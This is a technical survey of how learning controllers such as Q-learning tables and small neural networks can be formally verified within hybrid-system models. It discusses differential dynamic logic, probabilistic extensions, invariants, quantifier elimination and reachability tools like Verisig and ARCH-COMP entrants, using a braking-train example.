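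Both runs have probability zero. Under the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, a late train whose table favours coasting still accelerates about once in twenty decisions. The chance that it never accelerates is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, over 100 decisions and about 5 · 10⁻²³ over 1,000. Over an infinite run the chance is zero, although the run that always coasts still exists. Mathematicians say that Q-learning converges "almost surely", or with probability 1, meaning that the runs in which it doesn't converge have a total probability of zero.

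This is a claim about a probability measure that assigns probabilities to sets of infinite runs. Zhang uses the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem to build this measure from the probabilities of single steps. One way to prove convergence requires showing that, with probability 1, the step sizes used for each state and action add up to infinity. This condition fails on any run that never tries some action, because the step sizes for that action add up to 0.

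dL defines the meaning of a hybrid program as a set of pairs of start and end states. These pairs have no probabilities attached, and each run of a loop has finitely many rounds. The limit formula for value iteration avoids the need for infinite runs by fixing a round N after which all runs are accurate. No such N exists for Q-learning, even among its successful runs, because one may first accelerate in minute 3 and another in minute 3,000,000.

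A logician could still encode the claim in dL. A loop that adds 1 to a variable can define the whole numbers, and the binary digits of one real number can store an infinite sequence of coin tosses. "All sequences except a set of probability zero" then means that the real numbers encoding the exceptions can be covered by intervals of arbitrarily small total length. Similar coding would handle decision processes of every finite size. As with storing a whole table in one number, the encoding would be correct but useless in practice.

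### Likely and unlikely events

Safety claims often don't need the missing probabilities. Fulton and Platzer call dL's reading "possibilistic" and recommend it for safety unless a probabilistic answer is good enough. If a car independently runs the 5% risk from their disturbance example on each of 100 drives, its chance of escaping every time is 0.95¹⁰⁰, the same 0.6% as before. The disturbance will almost certainly happen, so a safety proof has to cover it. Nondeterministic choice does cover it, because it keeps every possible run. But the convergence claim then fails, because its proof has to discard the run without acceleration, which is possible but will almost certainly not happen.

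Even for safety, this reading can be too strict. Platzer objected in *Stochastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Stochastic Hybrid Programs* (2011) that a worst-case analysis "would let bad environment actions happen always". Sometimes there is no worst case. Neves, Proença and Souza, in *An Adequate While-Language for Stochastic Hybrid Computation* (2025), describe a car that starts 50 metres behind another and repeatedly decides whether to accelerate or brake. If the leader's acceleration varies between −1 and 1 metre per second squared, the follower can assume −1 and stay safe, though it must keep a larger gap. But if the time between decisions is random and has no upper limit, no gap is large enough for every delay. Collisions were rare in 50 simulated runs, but they did occur. In dL such a system is unsafe however rare collisions are, so an engineer would need their probability to judge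 how serious the risk is.

### Logics that add probability

In 2011, Platzer introduced stochastic dL, which replaces the free choice `α ∪ β` with a weighted one, so the ε-greedy rule becomes `0.1 Explore ⊕ 0.9 Greedy`. The command `x := *` draws a random number, for example uniformly between 0 and 1, and differential equations can include continuous random noise. Formulas can bound probabilities, as in "the train passes e with probability at most 1%".

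Platzer had to decide what such a bound should measure. Averaging over time would be misleading, since a car with a low average crash rate may still be likely to crash at some point during its first ride. Stochastic dL therefore looks at the largest value a quantity reaches during a run. In the paper's worked example, a point starts with x² + y² ≤ 1/3 and then moves under noise. The proof shows that x² + y² does not grow on average, and a theorem about such quantities then limits the probability of ever reaching 1 to at most 1/3. (The bound is generous. The noise in this example only pushes the point around a circle, so the true probability is 0.)

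The ε-greedy rule fits this logic well, but the environment it acts in may not, because every choice needs a probability and a modeller can no longer leave open what the car in front will do. Platzer listed nondeterminism as a future extension. The 2011 paper gives proof rules aimed at bounding the probability of failure, but it provides no prover to run them, and none of its examples includes a learner.

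Ten years later, Roberts, Kopylov and Nogin (2021), in *Semantics and Axiomatization for Stochastic Differential Dynamic Logic*, restored nondeterministic choice alongside random choice. They also reported an apparent error in the original proof that the probabilities are well defined. That proof approximated every stopping time by rational times, which can miss an event. For instance, if x grows from 0 at speed 1, x² equals 2 only at time √2, which is irrational. Under their repair, differential equations can stop only at times from a list fixed in advance, and a claim is valid if some list makes it true. They designed their rules for later implementation in a proof assistant, so this logic was also not yet implemented.

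When a program contains both free and random choices, we must decide whether a free choice may depend on the random draws. Suppose a program guesses heads or tails and then tosses a fair coin. Roberts and colleagues consider the worst choice separately for each random outcome, so under their reading the guess can match the toss every time. If the guess cannot depend on the toss, it is right half the time. This second reading suits a model of another driver, who doesn't know a learner's random numbers. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) develops proof rules for such choices.

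A separate line of work handles expected reward by replacing true-or-false conditions with numbers. In *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (2026), an "expectation" assigns a non-negative number, possibly infinite, to each program state, and the calculus computes its average value after a program runs. For example, if the expectation is 8 for a late train and 10 for one on time, a train that starts late might have an average of 9 after accelerating and 8 after coasting. *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (2025) presents a version that also allows free choices and computes the largest or smallest expected outcome, here 9 or 8. Taking the largest is the same step as the max in value iteration. These calculi can therefore state expected reward directly, which is awkward in dL. But they work on ordinary programs without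 differential equations, as does *Towards a Proof System for Probabilistic Dynamic Logic* (2024), although its title suggests a probabilistic version of dL.

### Tools for random hybrid systems

Neves and colleagues combine random draws with differential equations in an extended version of the tool Lince, which runs a program many times and plots the results or counts how often something happened. Lince is a simulator, so its results can be evidence that collisions are rare, but not proof. Their examples include random walks, a ball that receives random kicks, and the cruise controller, but no learning algorithm. They write that there is much less research on combining hybrid and probabilistic programming than on probabilistic programming alone.

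Probabilistic hybrid automata are another option. A hybrid automaton is a diagram of modes, such as "braking" and "accelerating", each with its own differential equations. A probabilistic one also assigns probabilities to the jumps between modes. Platzer's survey of earlier work mentions a first method for checking these automata up to a bounded depth. More generally, he found that most methods for random hybrid systems approximated the system or covered only a limited time. Such a method could bound the chance that a learning train overruns e within its first few cycles, but convergence concerns what happens beyond any fixed number of cycles.

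The mature tools are PRISM and Storm, which automatically compute probabilities and expected rewards for finite models such as Markov decision processes. To use them on a hybrid system, engineers first build a finite approximation with a known error (Abate, 2025, *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*). These approximations tend to be slow to compute or very large.

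A frozen policy suits such a tool because fixing the policy turns a finite decision process into a finite set of states with known transition probabilities. A policy that is still being learned is harder to model, because the state must also include the learner's table. The late-or-on-time train has three table entries. If each is rounded to one of 100 levels, there are a million possible tables and two million states, which is manageable. The 200-entry table from the earlier train example would have 10⁴⁰⁰ possible versions. Even the small model could not be used to decide whether learning converges, because the usual convergence theorem requires step sizes that keep shrinking. The state would then have to include the current step size, and the model would no longer be finite.

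Abate also describes proof methods that avoid finite approximations. The user or a neural network proposes a function of the system's state, and a checker confirms that it meets a given condition, such as that its expected value falls at every step. A theorem then implies a result about whole runs, which in some cases holds with probability 1. One such theorem, due to Robbins and Siegmund, states roughly that a non-negative quantity converges with probability 1 if it is expected not to rise, apart from disturbances with a finite total. Zhang uses the same theorem to prove that Q-learning converges. The mathematics for random physical systems therefore already overlaps with that for learners, although Abate's survey applies it to the behaviour of controlled systems and Zhang's proof has no differential equations.

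## Why does the proof become impractical when the learner is inside the model?

An engineer may be able to do without a convergence proof. Safety matters more for a train, and dL is well suited to stating safety claims. Suppose the learning train again starts at x = 0 with a speed of 10 metres per second, but e is now at 20 metres. Full braking stops the train after 12.5 metres, so Init is true and a safe controller exists. But if the train accelerates for the first second, it needs 29 metres in all to stop, as before. Even if it then brakes fully, it passes e about 0.9 seconds later at roughly 8.5 metres per second.

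The original train model rules this out with a guard, a test that must pass before the program can take an action. The two-cell learner had no guard on acceleration. Anyone modeling a learner has to decide whether to include a guard, and either choice causes problems for the proof.

### Keeping the guard

With the guard, the learner's choice of action becomes

```
Guarded  ≡  (u := 0; a := −B)
          ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); u := 1; a := A)
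```

At the start, the left side of the guard is 29, so the learner must brake. Two seconds later, the train is at 12 metres and moving at 2 metres per second. The left side has dropped to 17, and the learner may choose again. If it now accelerates whenever the guard permits, and each cycle lasts as long as the model allows, the train creeps forward in short bursts and comes to rest at exactly 20 metres.

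The loop invariant is the one from the original proof, x + v²/(2B) ≤ e. `Look`, `Reward`, `Best` and `Write` change the cell number, the reward and the table, none of which appears in the invariant. dL has an axiom that if P is true and a program changes none of the variables in P, then P is still true afterwards. A user who applies it can skip `Write` in one step, whether it has four branches or 60,000. An automatic proof attempt that splits the program into branches has to deal with every one, even though none of them changes x or v.

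Either way, the theorem is still that the train never passes e. The proof would work even if `Write` filled the table with arbitrary numbers. Modelling the learner has therefore added hundreds or thousands of variables without strengthening the theorem.

The same thing happens with neural networks. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) proves that a car steered by a network never leaves a straight road in a crosswind, assuming that the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The proof requires only that, for any two successive sensor readings between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's output lies within 1.25 of the earlier reading minus twice the later one. The proof holds for any function with this property, and a separate tool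 checks that the network has it.

Daggitt and colleagues separate the two tasks because the parts of a network, such as its individual weights, have no meaning on their own. A person can't use them to guide a proof in the way they can use the term v²/(2B) in the train's invariant, which is the braking distance.

### Removing the guard

Without the guard, safety has to follow from the learned values. For the train with e at 20 metres, the claim `Init → [Learner] Safe` is then false. The run that accelerates in the first second is a counterexample, so even better proof automation cannot prove the claim.

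The claim still fails with exploration switched off. All the table entries start at 0, so braking and accelerating tie, and `Greedy` allows either. The learner lowers an entry only after a bad experience, which here is the overrun that the proof is supposed to exclude. Overrunning e a few hundred times is a harmless part of learning in a simulator, but in service even the first overrun is an accident.

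The claim may become true once training has ended and an engineer has frozen the table. But it then applies only to that table, and proving it means examining the entries that decide when the train brakes. The proof does not cover the learning that produced those entries.

### Starting with very low values

There is an exception. Suppose the table has a cell for each combination of position and speed, in steps of 2 metres and 2 metres per second. Before training, an engineer marks every cell that contains a state where the guard would fail and sets its entry for accelerating to −1000. All other entries start at 0, and the learner always takes the action with the highest estimate, without exploring.

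This learner is safe, and dL can prove it. The invariant has three parts:

- x + v²/(2B) ≤ e,
- every entry for braking is at least 0,
- every entry for accelerating in a marked cell is −1000.

The learner brakes in a marked cell because its estimate for braking is higher than its estimate for accelerating. It never accelerates there, so `Write` never changes the −1000. The entries for braking cannot become negative. The reward is the distance travelled, which is never negative while the train stays short of e, and each update replaces an entry with a weighted average of its old value and a target that is at least 0.

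So safety can follow from a table that changes during operation. But the engineer needed the guard to decide which cells to mark, so the guard has only moved from the program into the table. It is also cruder there, because the engineer has to mark whole cells. In the cell from 10 to 12 metres and from 2 to 4 metres per second, the left side of the guard ranges from 15 to 21.5, and the whole cell has to be marked although the train could safely accelerate from much of it. The learner also never updates the entries that keep the train safe, so it has learned nothing about safety.

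The exception also fails if the learner explores or uses a neural network. A learner that explores can accelerate in a marked cell, and the first such decision can be fatal. A neural network has no separate entries to protect. In the small network described earlier, the weight f0 is part of the estimate for accelerating in every state. Suppose the train accelerates somewhere harmless and the estimate is 10 too low. With a step size of 0.1, the training step raises f0 by 1. This raises the estimate for accelerating in every state, including those where the train must brake.

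### Finding an invariant

The proof for the marked table worked because somebody had thought of an invariant. No algorithm can do this in general, because the validity of dL formulas is undecidable, which means that no procedure gives the right answer for every formula in finite time. Hybrid programs can contain counters, and any computation can be written with counters. If a final step then moves the train past e, the train is safe exactly when the computation never finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all computations. Developers must therefore combine manual effort with automation that relies on heuristics, as Fulton and Platzer write.

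Whether a proof is practical depends on whether someone can find an invariant for the program. For the guarded train, the invariant is one inequality with a physical meaning. For an unguarded network that trains in service, the invariant would have to describe a set of weights that contains the initial weights and that no possible training step can leave, and every network with weights in that set would have to brake where necessary. Undecidability alone does not explain why learners are hard, because it applies to the whole logic, and KeYmaera X proves many formulas in that logic automatically.

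Requiring every weight to lie between −10 and 10 does not give an invariant, because a training step can push a weight of 10 higher. If the modeller has the program cut off larger values, the bound holds, but the set still contains the network with f0 = 10, g0 = −10 and all other weights 0, which outputs 10 for accelerating and −10 for braking in every state. A smaller set might exclude such networks, but then some training step may lead out of it. The set would have to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe networks, in twelve dimensions for this toy example and in 4,482 for the network with two layers of 64 units.

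### The cost of arithmetic

Even with an invariant, the prover still has to check formulas about real numbers. Quantifier elimination does this by removing variables bound by "for all" or "there exists". For instance, the statement

```
∀t (0 ≤ t ≤ 1 → x + vt ≤ e)
```

is equivalent to x ≤ e ∧ x + v ≤ e, which no longer mentions t. The procedure works for every formula built from polynomials, but it can be extremely slow.

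According to *Pseudo-Complex Quantifier Elimination* (2026), the computation needed for quantifier elimination is doubly exponential in the worst case, growing roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. For n = 3 this is 256, and for n = 6 it is about 18 quintillion. If a formula switches only a limited number of times between "for all" and "there exists", the growth is singly exponential. Safety proofs usually need few switches, but with a 200-entry table, even singly exponential growth gives 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

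These are worst cases, and many formulas are far easier. In the 2026 comparison, KeYmaera X took an average of 0.63 seconds on each small example it proved automatically. In the larger case studies, automatic proofs took at most 4.1 seconds each, while the longest scripted proof took 31.2 seconds. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues attribute the extra time to the three examples that needed scripts, whose formulas took the external arithmetic solver longer to process.

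Variables that have nothing to do with the claim can also slow the proof. *Pseudo-Complex Quantifier Elimination* describes an algorithm whose complexity is doubly exponential in the total number of variables, whether or not the formula quantifies over them. A proof about the guarded learner should therefore discard every assumption about the table before calling the solver, because the irrelevant entries may otherwise make an easy formula intractable.

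The solvers also affect how trustworthy a proof is. Platzer reports that the part of KeYmaera X that must be correct has fewer than 2,000 lines of code, but the prover passes real arithmetic to Mathematica or Z3, two much larger programs. Some procedures produce a proof that a small program can check, but in 2019 they could handle only problems with few dimensions. The 2026 comparison still lists the external solvers as programs that must be trusted, with a verified alternative under development.

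### Beyond polynomials

Quantifier elimination does not apply to tanh, because tanh is not a polynomial. Adding smooth functions to real arithmetic can make it undecidable. The standard example is sine, which is 0 exactly at the multiples of π, so formulas with sine can pick out the whole numbers, and whole-number arithmetic has no complete set of rules. This argument does not apply to tanh, which is 0 only once, but KeYmaera X has no complete procedure for tanh either. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) lists safety as decidable for frozen networks built from polynomial or piecewise linear functions, which include max(0, z), but not for the wider class that includes the sigmoid, a shifted and rescaled tanh.

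KeYmaera X handles tanh through the differential equation that defines it. Gallicchio and colleagues show how to prove the bound tanh(z)² < 1 this way. The bound holds at z = 0, where tanh is 0. The prover then treats z as a quantity that moves away from 0 in either direction and shows that the bound continues to hold, because the slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², which approaches 0 as tanh approaches 1 or −1. KeYmaera X then replaces each tanh term with a new variable whose square is below 1. This leaves only polynomials and square roots, which the solver can handle.

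This was enough for their two interacting neurons, but it is too coarse for the train. After the replacement, the only constraint on h1 and h2 is that they lie between −1 and 1. The estimate for accelerating could then be anything between f0 − |f1| − |f2| and f0 + |f1| + |f2|. If the top of this range lies below every possible estimate for braking, the network provably brakes in every state. But a useful network accelerates in some states and brakes in others, so the proof needs bounds on tanh that depend on position and speed.

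Such bounds are always available in principle. *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions* (Platzer and Qian, 2025) replaces a function such as tanh with a polynomial that stays within a chosen error δ of it, and proves that dL can then establish every true statement up to that approximation, as long as its variables range over bounded intervals. Statements that use only strict inequalities have exact proofs. "This frozen network prefers braking throughout the danger zone" can take that form, because position and speed have natural limits. The weights of a network in training have no limits unless the program imposes them. The theorem also does not guarantee short proofs, and the resulting polynomial formulas still require quantifier elimination.

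### When the learner changes

The original train proof holds for all positive values of A, B and T, so a new engine or a faster computer does not invalidate it. A proof about a learner can treat the step size and the discount factor in the same way. But most changes to a learner alter the program itself. A finer table or an extra hidden unit adds variables and assignments, and switching from Q-learning to another method replaces the update rule. If safety depends on the learned values, each of these changes requires a new proof. Retraining a frozen network also requires one, because it changes every weight that the proof refers to.

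Fulton and colleagues criticise purely statistical safety cases, arguing that even a slight modification to a self-driving car would mean collecting all the evidence again. A formal proof that depends on the learned values has the same weakness, and machine-learning engineers modify their systems constantly.

### What practitioners say

People who build and use these tools generally keep neural networks out of their models. Mitsch writes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that including one verbatim in a formal model typically makes safety analysis over unlimited time infeasible. Mitsch is referring to a network that has already finished training, and replaces it with a description of which outputs to expect for which inputs.

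Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer define a hybrid program that computes exactly what a neural network with fixed weights computes. They use this program to give their safety theorem a precise meaning, but they verify the network with other software. They write that reasoning about networks of realistic size is "far beyond the intended purpose" of dL's proof rules.

According to Fulton and colleagues, a typical model of a car or a quadcopter might have 10 to 15 differential equations, which refer directly to positions and speeds. Tools can sometimes analyse far larger systems, but only if the equations are affine (linear apart from constant terms) and only for certain properties. These equations are only loosely comparable to a learner's table entries and weights, which change through assignments and stay constant while the train moves. Still, a person can reason about a model with 15 equations for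 physical quantities much more easily than one with thousands of unexplained weights.

### A proof with no learning in it

Proofs can be laborious even when the model contains no learner. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Daisuke Ishii studied the part of Autoware that steers a vehicle along a planned path. Ishii first wrote a model that follows the software fairly closely, leaving the acceleration controller as an unspecified function. The model's equations contain sines, cosines and a tangent, and its properties were difficult to prove in KeYmaera X.

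Ishii therefore moved to a simpler model from earlier work on ground robots. It describes the target's position as seen from the vehicle, which removes the trigonometric functions. It also replaces the steering and acceleration rules with a free choice among permitted values. The model has four differential equations, one of which only tracks time.

Proofs for almost the same model already existed, but they relied on proof commands that recent releases of KeYmaera X no longer offer. Ishii redid them from scratch in version 5.1.2, keeping their overall structure. The safety proof shows that the vehicle stays within a band around the arc to its target and has a suitable speed if it gets there. This proof needed manual case splits, for example on whether the vehicle was accelerating or braking, followed by algebraic rearrangement. A second proof shows that the vehicle can reach the target whether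 it starts too slow, too fast or within the desired speed range, and handles each case separately.

The proofs apply to Autoware only when its behaviour fits the simplified model, so Ishii also used simulation to check whether it does. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, about 84% of the recorded stretches in the simpler of two simulators met all the model's conditions, and the vehicle reached its target in every one of them. The proofs do not cover the other 16%, although the vehicle sometimes reached its target there too.

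Language models can now write some KeYmaera X proofs that previously took an expert days, so proofs may come to take less work. But Ishii started with a true claim, a handful of variables with physical meanings, and an earlier proof to follow. A model that includes an unguarded learner has thousands of variables and no known invariant, and the claim to be proved is usually false while the learner is still exploring.

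## Do automatic reachability tools cope better with learned controllers?

Reachability tools such as Flow* do not need an invariant from the user, so they avoid the step that made an unguarded learner hard to verify in KeYmaera X. They can verify many systems with small neural networks, but the guarantees usually cover only a fixed period of time and apply only to networks that have stopped learning.

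### Following all trajectories at once

Suppose the train may start at any speed between 11 and 13 metres per second. A tool cannot simulate each of the infinitely many possible trajectories, so it computes a set that contains all of them for a short time step, uses the end of that set as the start of the next step, and continues until the time limit. This chain of sets is called a flowpipe.

Flow* describes each set with a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) explains how a single step works. The tool puts a rough polynomial solution into the differential equation and integrates to get a better polynomial, and repeats this a few times. It then picks an error interval and runs the calculation again with the interval included. If the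 resulting error fits inside that interval, the true solutions are guaranteed to lie within the Taylor model. Otherwise the tool tries a larger interval.

The computed set must always contain the true one, so it tends to be too large, and the excess can grow from step to step. Suppose a controller keeps the train near 12 metres per second by setting a := (12 − v)/2 once per second. After one second, speeds that were between 11 and 13 are between 11.5 and 12.5. A crude tool that stores only ranges would add the range of v, 11 to 13, to the range of a, −0.5 to 0.5, and get 10.5 to 13.5, because the ranges omit the fact that only slow trains accelerate. After ten seconds, the true speeds differ by at most about 2 millimetres per second, but the computed range is about 115 metres per second wide.

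A Taylor model avoids this mistake. It represents the speed as 12 + s and the acceleration as −s/2, with s between −1 and 1, so the new speed is 12 + s/2. But a neural network is not a polynomial, so the model can only approximate it with one. The approximation error goes into an interval, which does not preserve the connection between speed and acceleration. Tools that use one kind of set for the physics and another for the network have a similar problem. According to *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, converting between the two loses dependencies in every control cycle, and the accumulated error soon makes the result useless.

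The guarantee stops at the time limit because the tool has computed only finitely many steps. It extends to all later times if every state at the end of a cycle lies within the set from the previous cycle, because later cycles then cannot add new states. In the example, the true speed range passes this test after one second, since 11.5 to 12.5 lies within 11 to 13, but the crude tool's range never passes it.

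### A network made of differential equations

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, put a neural network into a hybrid system almost literally. Their tool turns each neuron into a differential equation and passes the whole system to Flow*. For the two hidden units of the small train network, the idea looks like this as a hybrid program:

```
z1 := k1·x + l1·v + b1;   z2 := k2·x + l2·v + b2;
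h1 := 0;  h2 := 0;  s := 0;
{h1′ = z1·(1 − h1²), h2′ = z2·(1 − h2²), s′ = 1 & s ≤ 1};
?(s = 1)
```

The variable s is an artificial clock, and the train does not move while the clock runs. The solution for h1 is tanh(z1·s), so when s reaches 1, h1 equals the value the network would compute. For z1 = 2, h1 rises from 0 to about 0.96. Ivanov and colleagues mainly use the sigmoid, which satisfies a similar equation and starts at 0.5.

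In a deeper network, the values of one layer determine the weighted sums for the next, and the clock resets to zero. The hybrid system therefore has one mode per layer plus a starting mode. It needs two variables for each neuron in a layer, for its value and its weighted sum. Each layer reuses these variables, so extra layers add only modes. In tests on networks alone, with up to ten layers and 128 neurons per layer, the running time grew in proportion to the number of layers.

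The main test was Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning problem in which a weak car must first drive up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb another. People usually count the task as solved if the average reward over 100 trials is at least 90. Ivanov and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and they wanted to prove that it would earn a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4.

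This range had to be divided into 13 pieces because the network acts very differently from different starting points, and a single large set would have produced too much error. Verisig proved the claim for 12 pieces in a total of about three hours, for runs of up to 112 steps. It failed on the piece from −0.6 to −0.59. A simulation from −0.6 then earned a reward of only 88, which showed that the claim was false there and that the failed proof had pointed to a real weakness in the policy.

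In a second test, a network with two layers of 20 neurons steered a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Verisig proved that the quadrotor would stay within 0.32 metres of its planned path for 30 steps. It did this in 16 pieces, which took between 11 and 59 minutes each. The network chooses among eight fixed actions, so whenever the computed set contains states that lead to different actions, Verisig has to follow each action separately. The number of cases can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. The learning train would cause the same problem wherever its estimates for braking and accelerating are equal.

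### What Verisig 2.0 changed

Later versions moved away from the literal encoding. *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* approximates the sigmoid by a polynomial with a bounded error, which scales better. *Verisig 2.0* also computes a Taylor model for each neuron directly and adds two techniques to limit the error.

One technique rotates the set before enclosing it in a box. An upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area, while a box turned the same way fits exactly. The other technique, shrink wrapping, replaces a Taylor model whose error interval has become too large with a slightly bigger one that has no error interval, so the tool can again track the whole set as a polynomial. Verisig 2.0 can also process the neurons of a layer in parallel.

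On the small Mountain Car network, the older version of Verisig took 33 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 48. With 200 neurons per layer, the older version's error grew too large for a proof, while Verisig 2.0 finished in 21 minutes on 40 processor cores. For a model racing car with 21 distance measurements and two layers of 64 neurons, Verisig 2.0 cut the time from over 14 hours to 57 minutes. NNV, another tool in the comparison, proved none of the properties because its methods suit networks that use max(0, z) as their activation function.

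These tools can fail even on small networks. In one benchmark with only two physical variables and a network with two layers of 20 neurons, none of the four tools compared could verify the version with tanh.

### The 2026 competition

The annual ARCH-COMP comparison also has a category for physical systems with neural network controllers. In 2026, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted twelve benchmarks, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in that category's *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. No network had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. Many of them imitate an existing controller, but the docking and navigation networks came from reinforcement learning. The following five benchmarks show the range of results:

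| Benchmark | Time limit | Control cycles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 50 | All four tools proved it safe in 3.2 seconds or less. |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 20 s | 20 | Three tools proved it safe in 3 to 66 seconds. |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 50 | CORA needed 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach 58 minutes. |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 10 s | 500 | CORA succeeded after shrinking each starting range to 40%. |
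| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 | No tool solved it. |

The docking network has two layers of 256 neurons, and the spacecraft's speed limit rises with its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear limit for the failures. JuliaReach did prove the docking controller safe once the range of starting speeds was halved.

Some benchmarks have unsafe controllers, and the tools can prove that too. Three tools found a starting state from which the airplane leaves its permitted range under the network's control. The result can also depend on how a tool models the controller. On the single pendulum, three tools modeled the network as acting every 0.05 seconds and proved that it meets the specification. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum misses its target range.

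How a network is trained can affect how hard it is to verify more than its size does. The navigation benchmark has two networks with the same architecture, one trained on single points and the other on whole sets of states. CORA verified the set-trained network in 2.3 seconds but took almost seven minutes for the point-trained one, which JuliaReach could not verify.

The benchmarks and hardware were the same as in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), and the four returning tools solved essentially the same problems as before. The clearest progress was in speed. JuliaReach's time for one double-pendulum controller fell from 40 minutes to 14.

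### Seconds or forever

Mitsch wrote in 2024 that over-approximation limits such guarantees to "at most seconds" in practice, which is too short for a flight lasting hours. The 2026 competition results are broadly consistent with this: the longest complete proof covers 20 seconds, and JuliaReach's docking proof covers 40 seconds from a smaller starting set. But the organisers choose the time limits, so these figures do not show how far each tool could go. The number of control cycles may be a better measure of difficulty, since the tool must pass the set through the network again in every cycle. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent control steps make the balanced pole hard.

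*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) is a clear exception published since then. It verifies cruise control for unlimited time, using a network that divides the states into finitely many cells and assigns one action to each, much like the train's table. Within a cell the action is known exactly, so the tool does not have to bound the network's output.

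When the computed set reaches a collision, the method searches for earlier cycles in which a different action would have prevented it, and changes the action only in the cells concerned. All five cruise controllers needed repairs. For each repaired controller, the sets stopped growing within 200 control cycles. Verification and repair together took about 19 seconds per controller when the method was given only the definition of a collision. The repaired controllers also earned more reward on average, 3,861 compared with 2,434 before repair.

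Kresse and colleagues also certified three spacecraft docking controllers up to the moment of docking. They trained these cell-based controllers themselves, so the competition's docking network remains unsolved. The method changed at most 3,309 cells out of more than 300 million. In a third task, a car controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the tool found a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells made the proof succeed. The original controller may have had a rare fault, or it may have been safe and the computed set too large.

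These systems have few variables (cruise control has two), and Kresse and colleagues say the main remaining challenge is handling larger ones. Shen and Chou handle up to 72 dimensions on graphics processors by keeping their polynomials almost linear, but they compute reachable sets over short planning horizons. A control envelope is another way to prove that a frozen network is safe for unlimited time.

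### When the weights change

All of these results concern networks with fixed weights. Ivanov and colleagues state that the weights in Verisig are "known and fixed". Shen and Chou compute reachable sets during training and penalise networks whose sets are large, but each calculation still treats the current weights as constants.

If the train keeps learning in service, the network's weights are part of the train's state. The toy network then has 14 uncertain quantities instead of two, and the network with two layers of 64 units has 4,484.

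Each training step also multiplies these quantities with one another. For example, the update for k1 multiplies the prediction error d by the weight f1, the slope 1 − h1² and the position p. The error contains the product f1·h1, and h1 depends on k1. Even if we replaced tanh with a straight line, the new k1 would be a polynomial of degree five in the old weights. The degree can reach 21 after two steps and 89 after three. A tool has to cut these polynomials off at some degree and move the rest into the error interval. Even if it kept only the terms up to degree two, each weight of the larger network would need about ten million terms.

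Storing only a range for each weight uses far fewer computing resources, but it repeats the mistake from the cruise-control example. Suppose f1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, h1 is 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and everything else is fixed. A larger f1 leads to a smaller d, so the true update narrows the range of f1 by 2.5%. Calculating with ranges alone treats f1 and d as independent, which widens the range by 2.5% instead. After 1,000 such updates, the computed range is about ten billion wide.

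Researchers in machine-learning security do compute ranges of this kind, to find which networks could result if an attacker altered some of the training data. The algorithm in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) starts from known weights and keeps a lower and an upper bound for each. At every training step, it bounds the update over all weights within the current ranges and all permitted changes to the data. A theorem guarantees that the final weights lie within the final ranges. *FullCert* (2024) also encloses every network the attacker could cause, but its over-approximation includes others too. Finding the exact set of possible updates is intractable, according to *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), so these methods accept bounds that are wider than the exact set.

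*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a nonlinear dynamical system and connects its work to reachability analysis. It also obtains tighter bounds by solving optimisation problems. The paper reports that its optimisation covers several training iterations, while the closest earlier work with such optimisation covered only one.

This is the nearest existing work to a reachability analysis of a learner, but it assumes a stored dataset that an attacker can change only within set limits. A learning train instead produces its own data. If the weights are uncertain, the tool may be unable to determine whether the train brakes or accelerates, which makes the next position, reward and update uncertain too.

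### A billion dimensions

Reachability analysis can work even with a billion variables. *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (Bak, Tran and Johnson, 2018) analyses a model of that size, which describes heat spreading through a solid. The model is affine, meaning its equations have the form x′ = Ax + b, where the matrix A and vector b are fixed. The state at any time is therefore a known affine function of the starting state. The tool can compute the reachable states at each time step directly from the starting states, without enclosing one approximate set in another.

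Even so, the direct method would need too much memory. For a million variables, the matrix that links the starting state to a later one has 10¹² entries and needs about 8 terabytes. Bak and colleagues avoid computing it in full. If only a few directions in the starting state are uncertain, or the safety condition concerns only a few combinations of variables, a few simulations provide all the necessary entries. These simulations are fast because most entries of A are zero. Their method checks safety only at discrete points in time, and it uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic because strictly bounding every rounding error would be infeasible at this scale.

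A learner can share some of these advantages. An engineer knows the initial weights exactly, and the safety condition for the train concerns only its position. But a training step multiplies weights by other weights, so no fixed matrix describes it. The prediction error also depends on many weights and changes most of them, so any matrix for the step would have few zero entries. And the path splits whenever the learner could either brake or accelerate.

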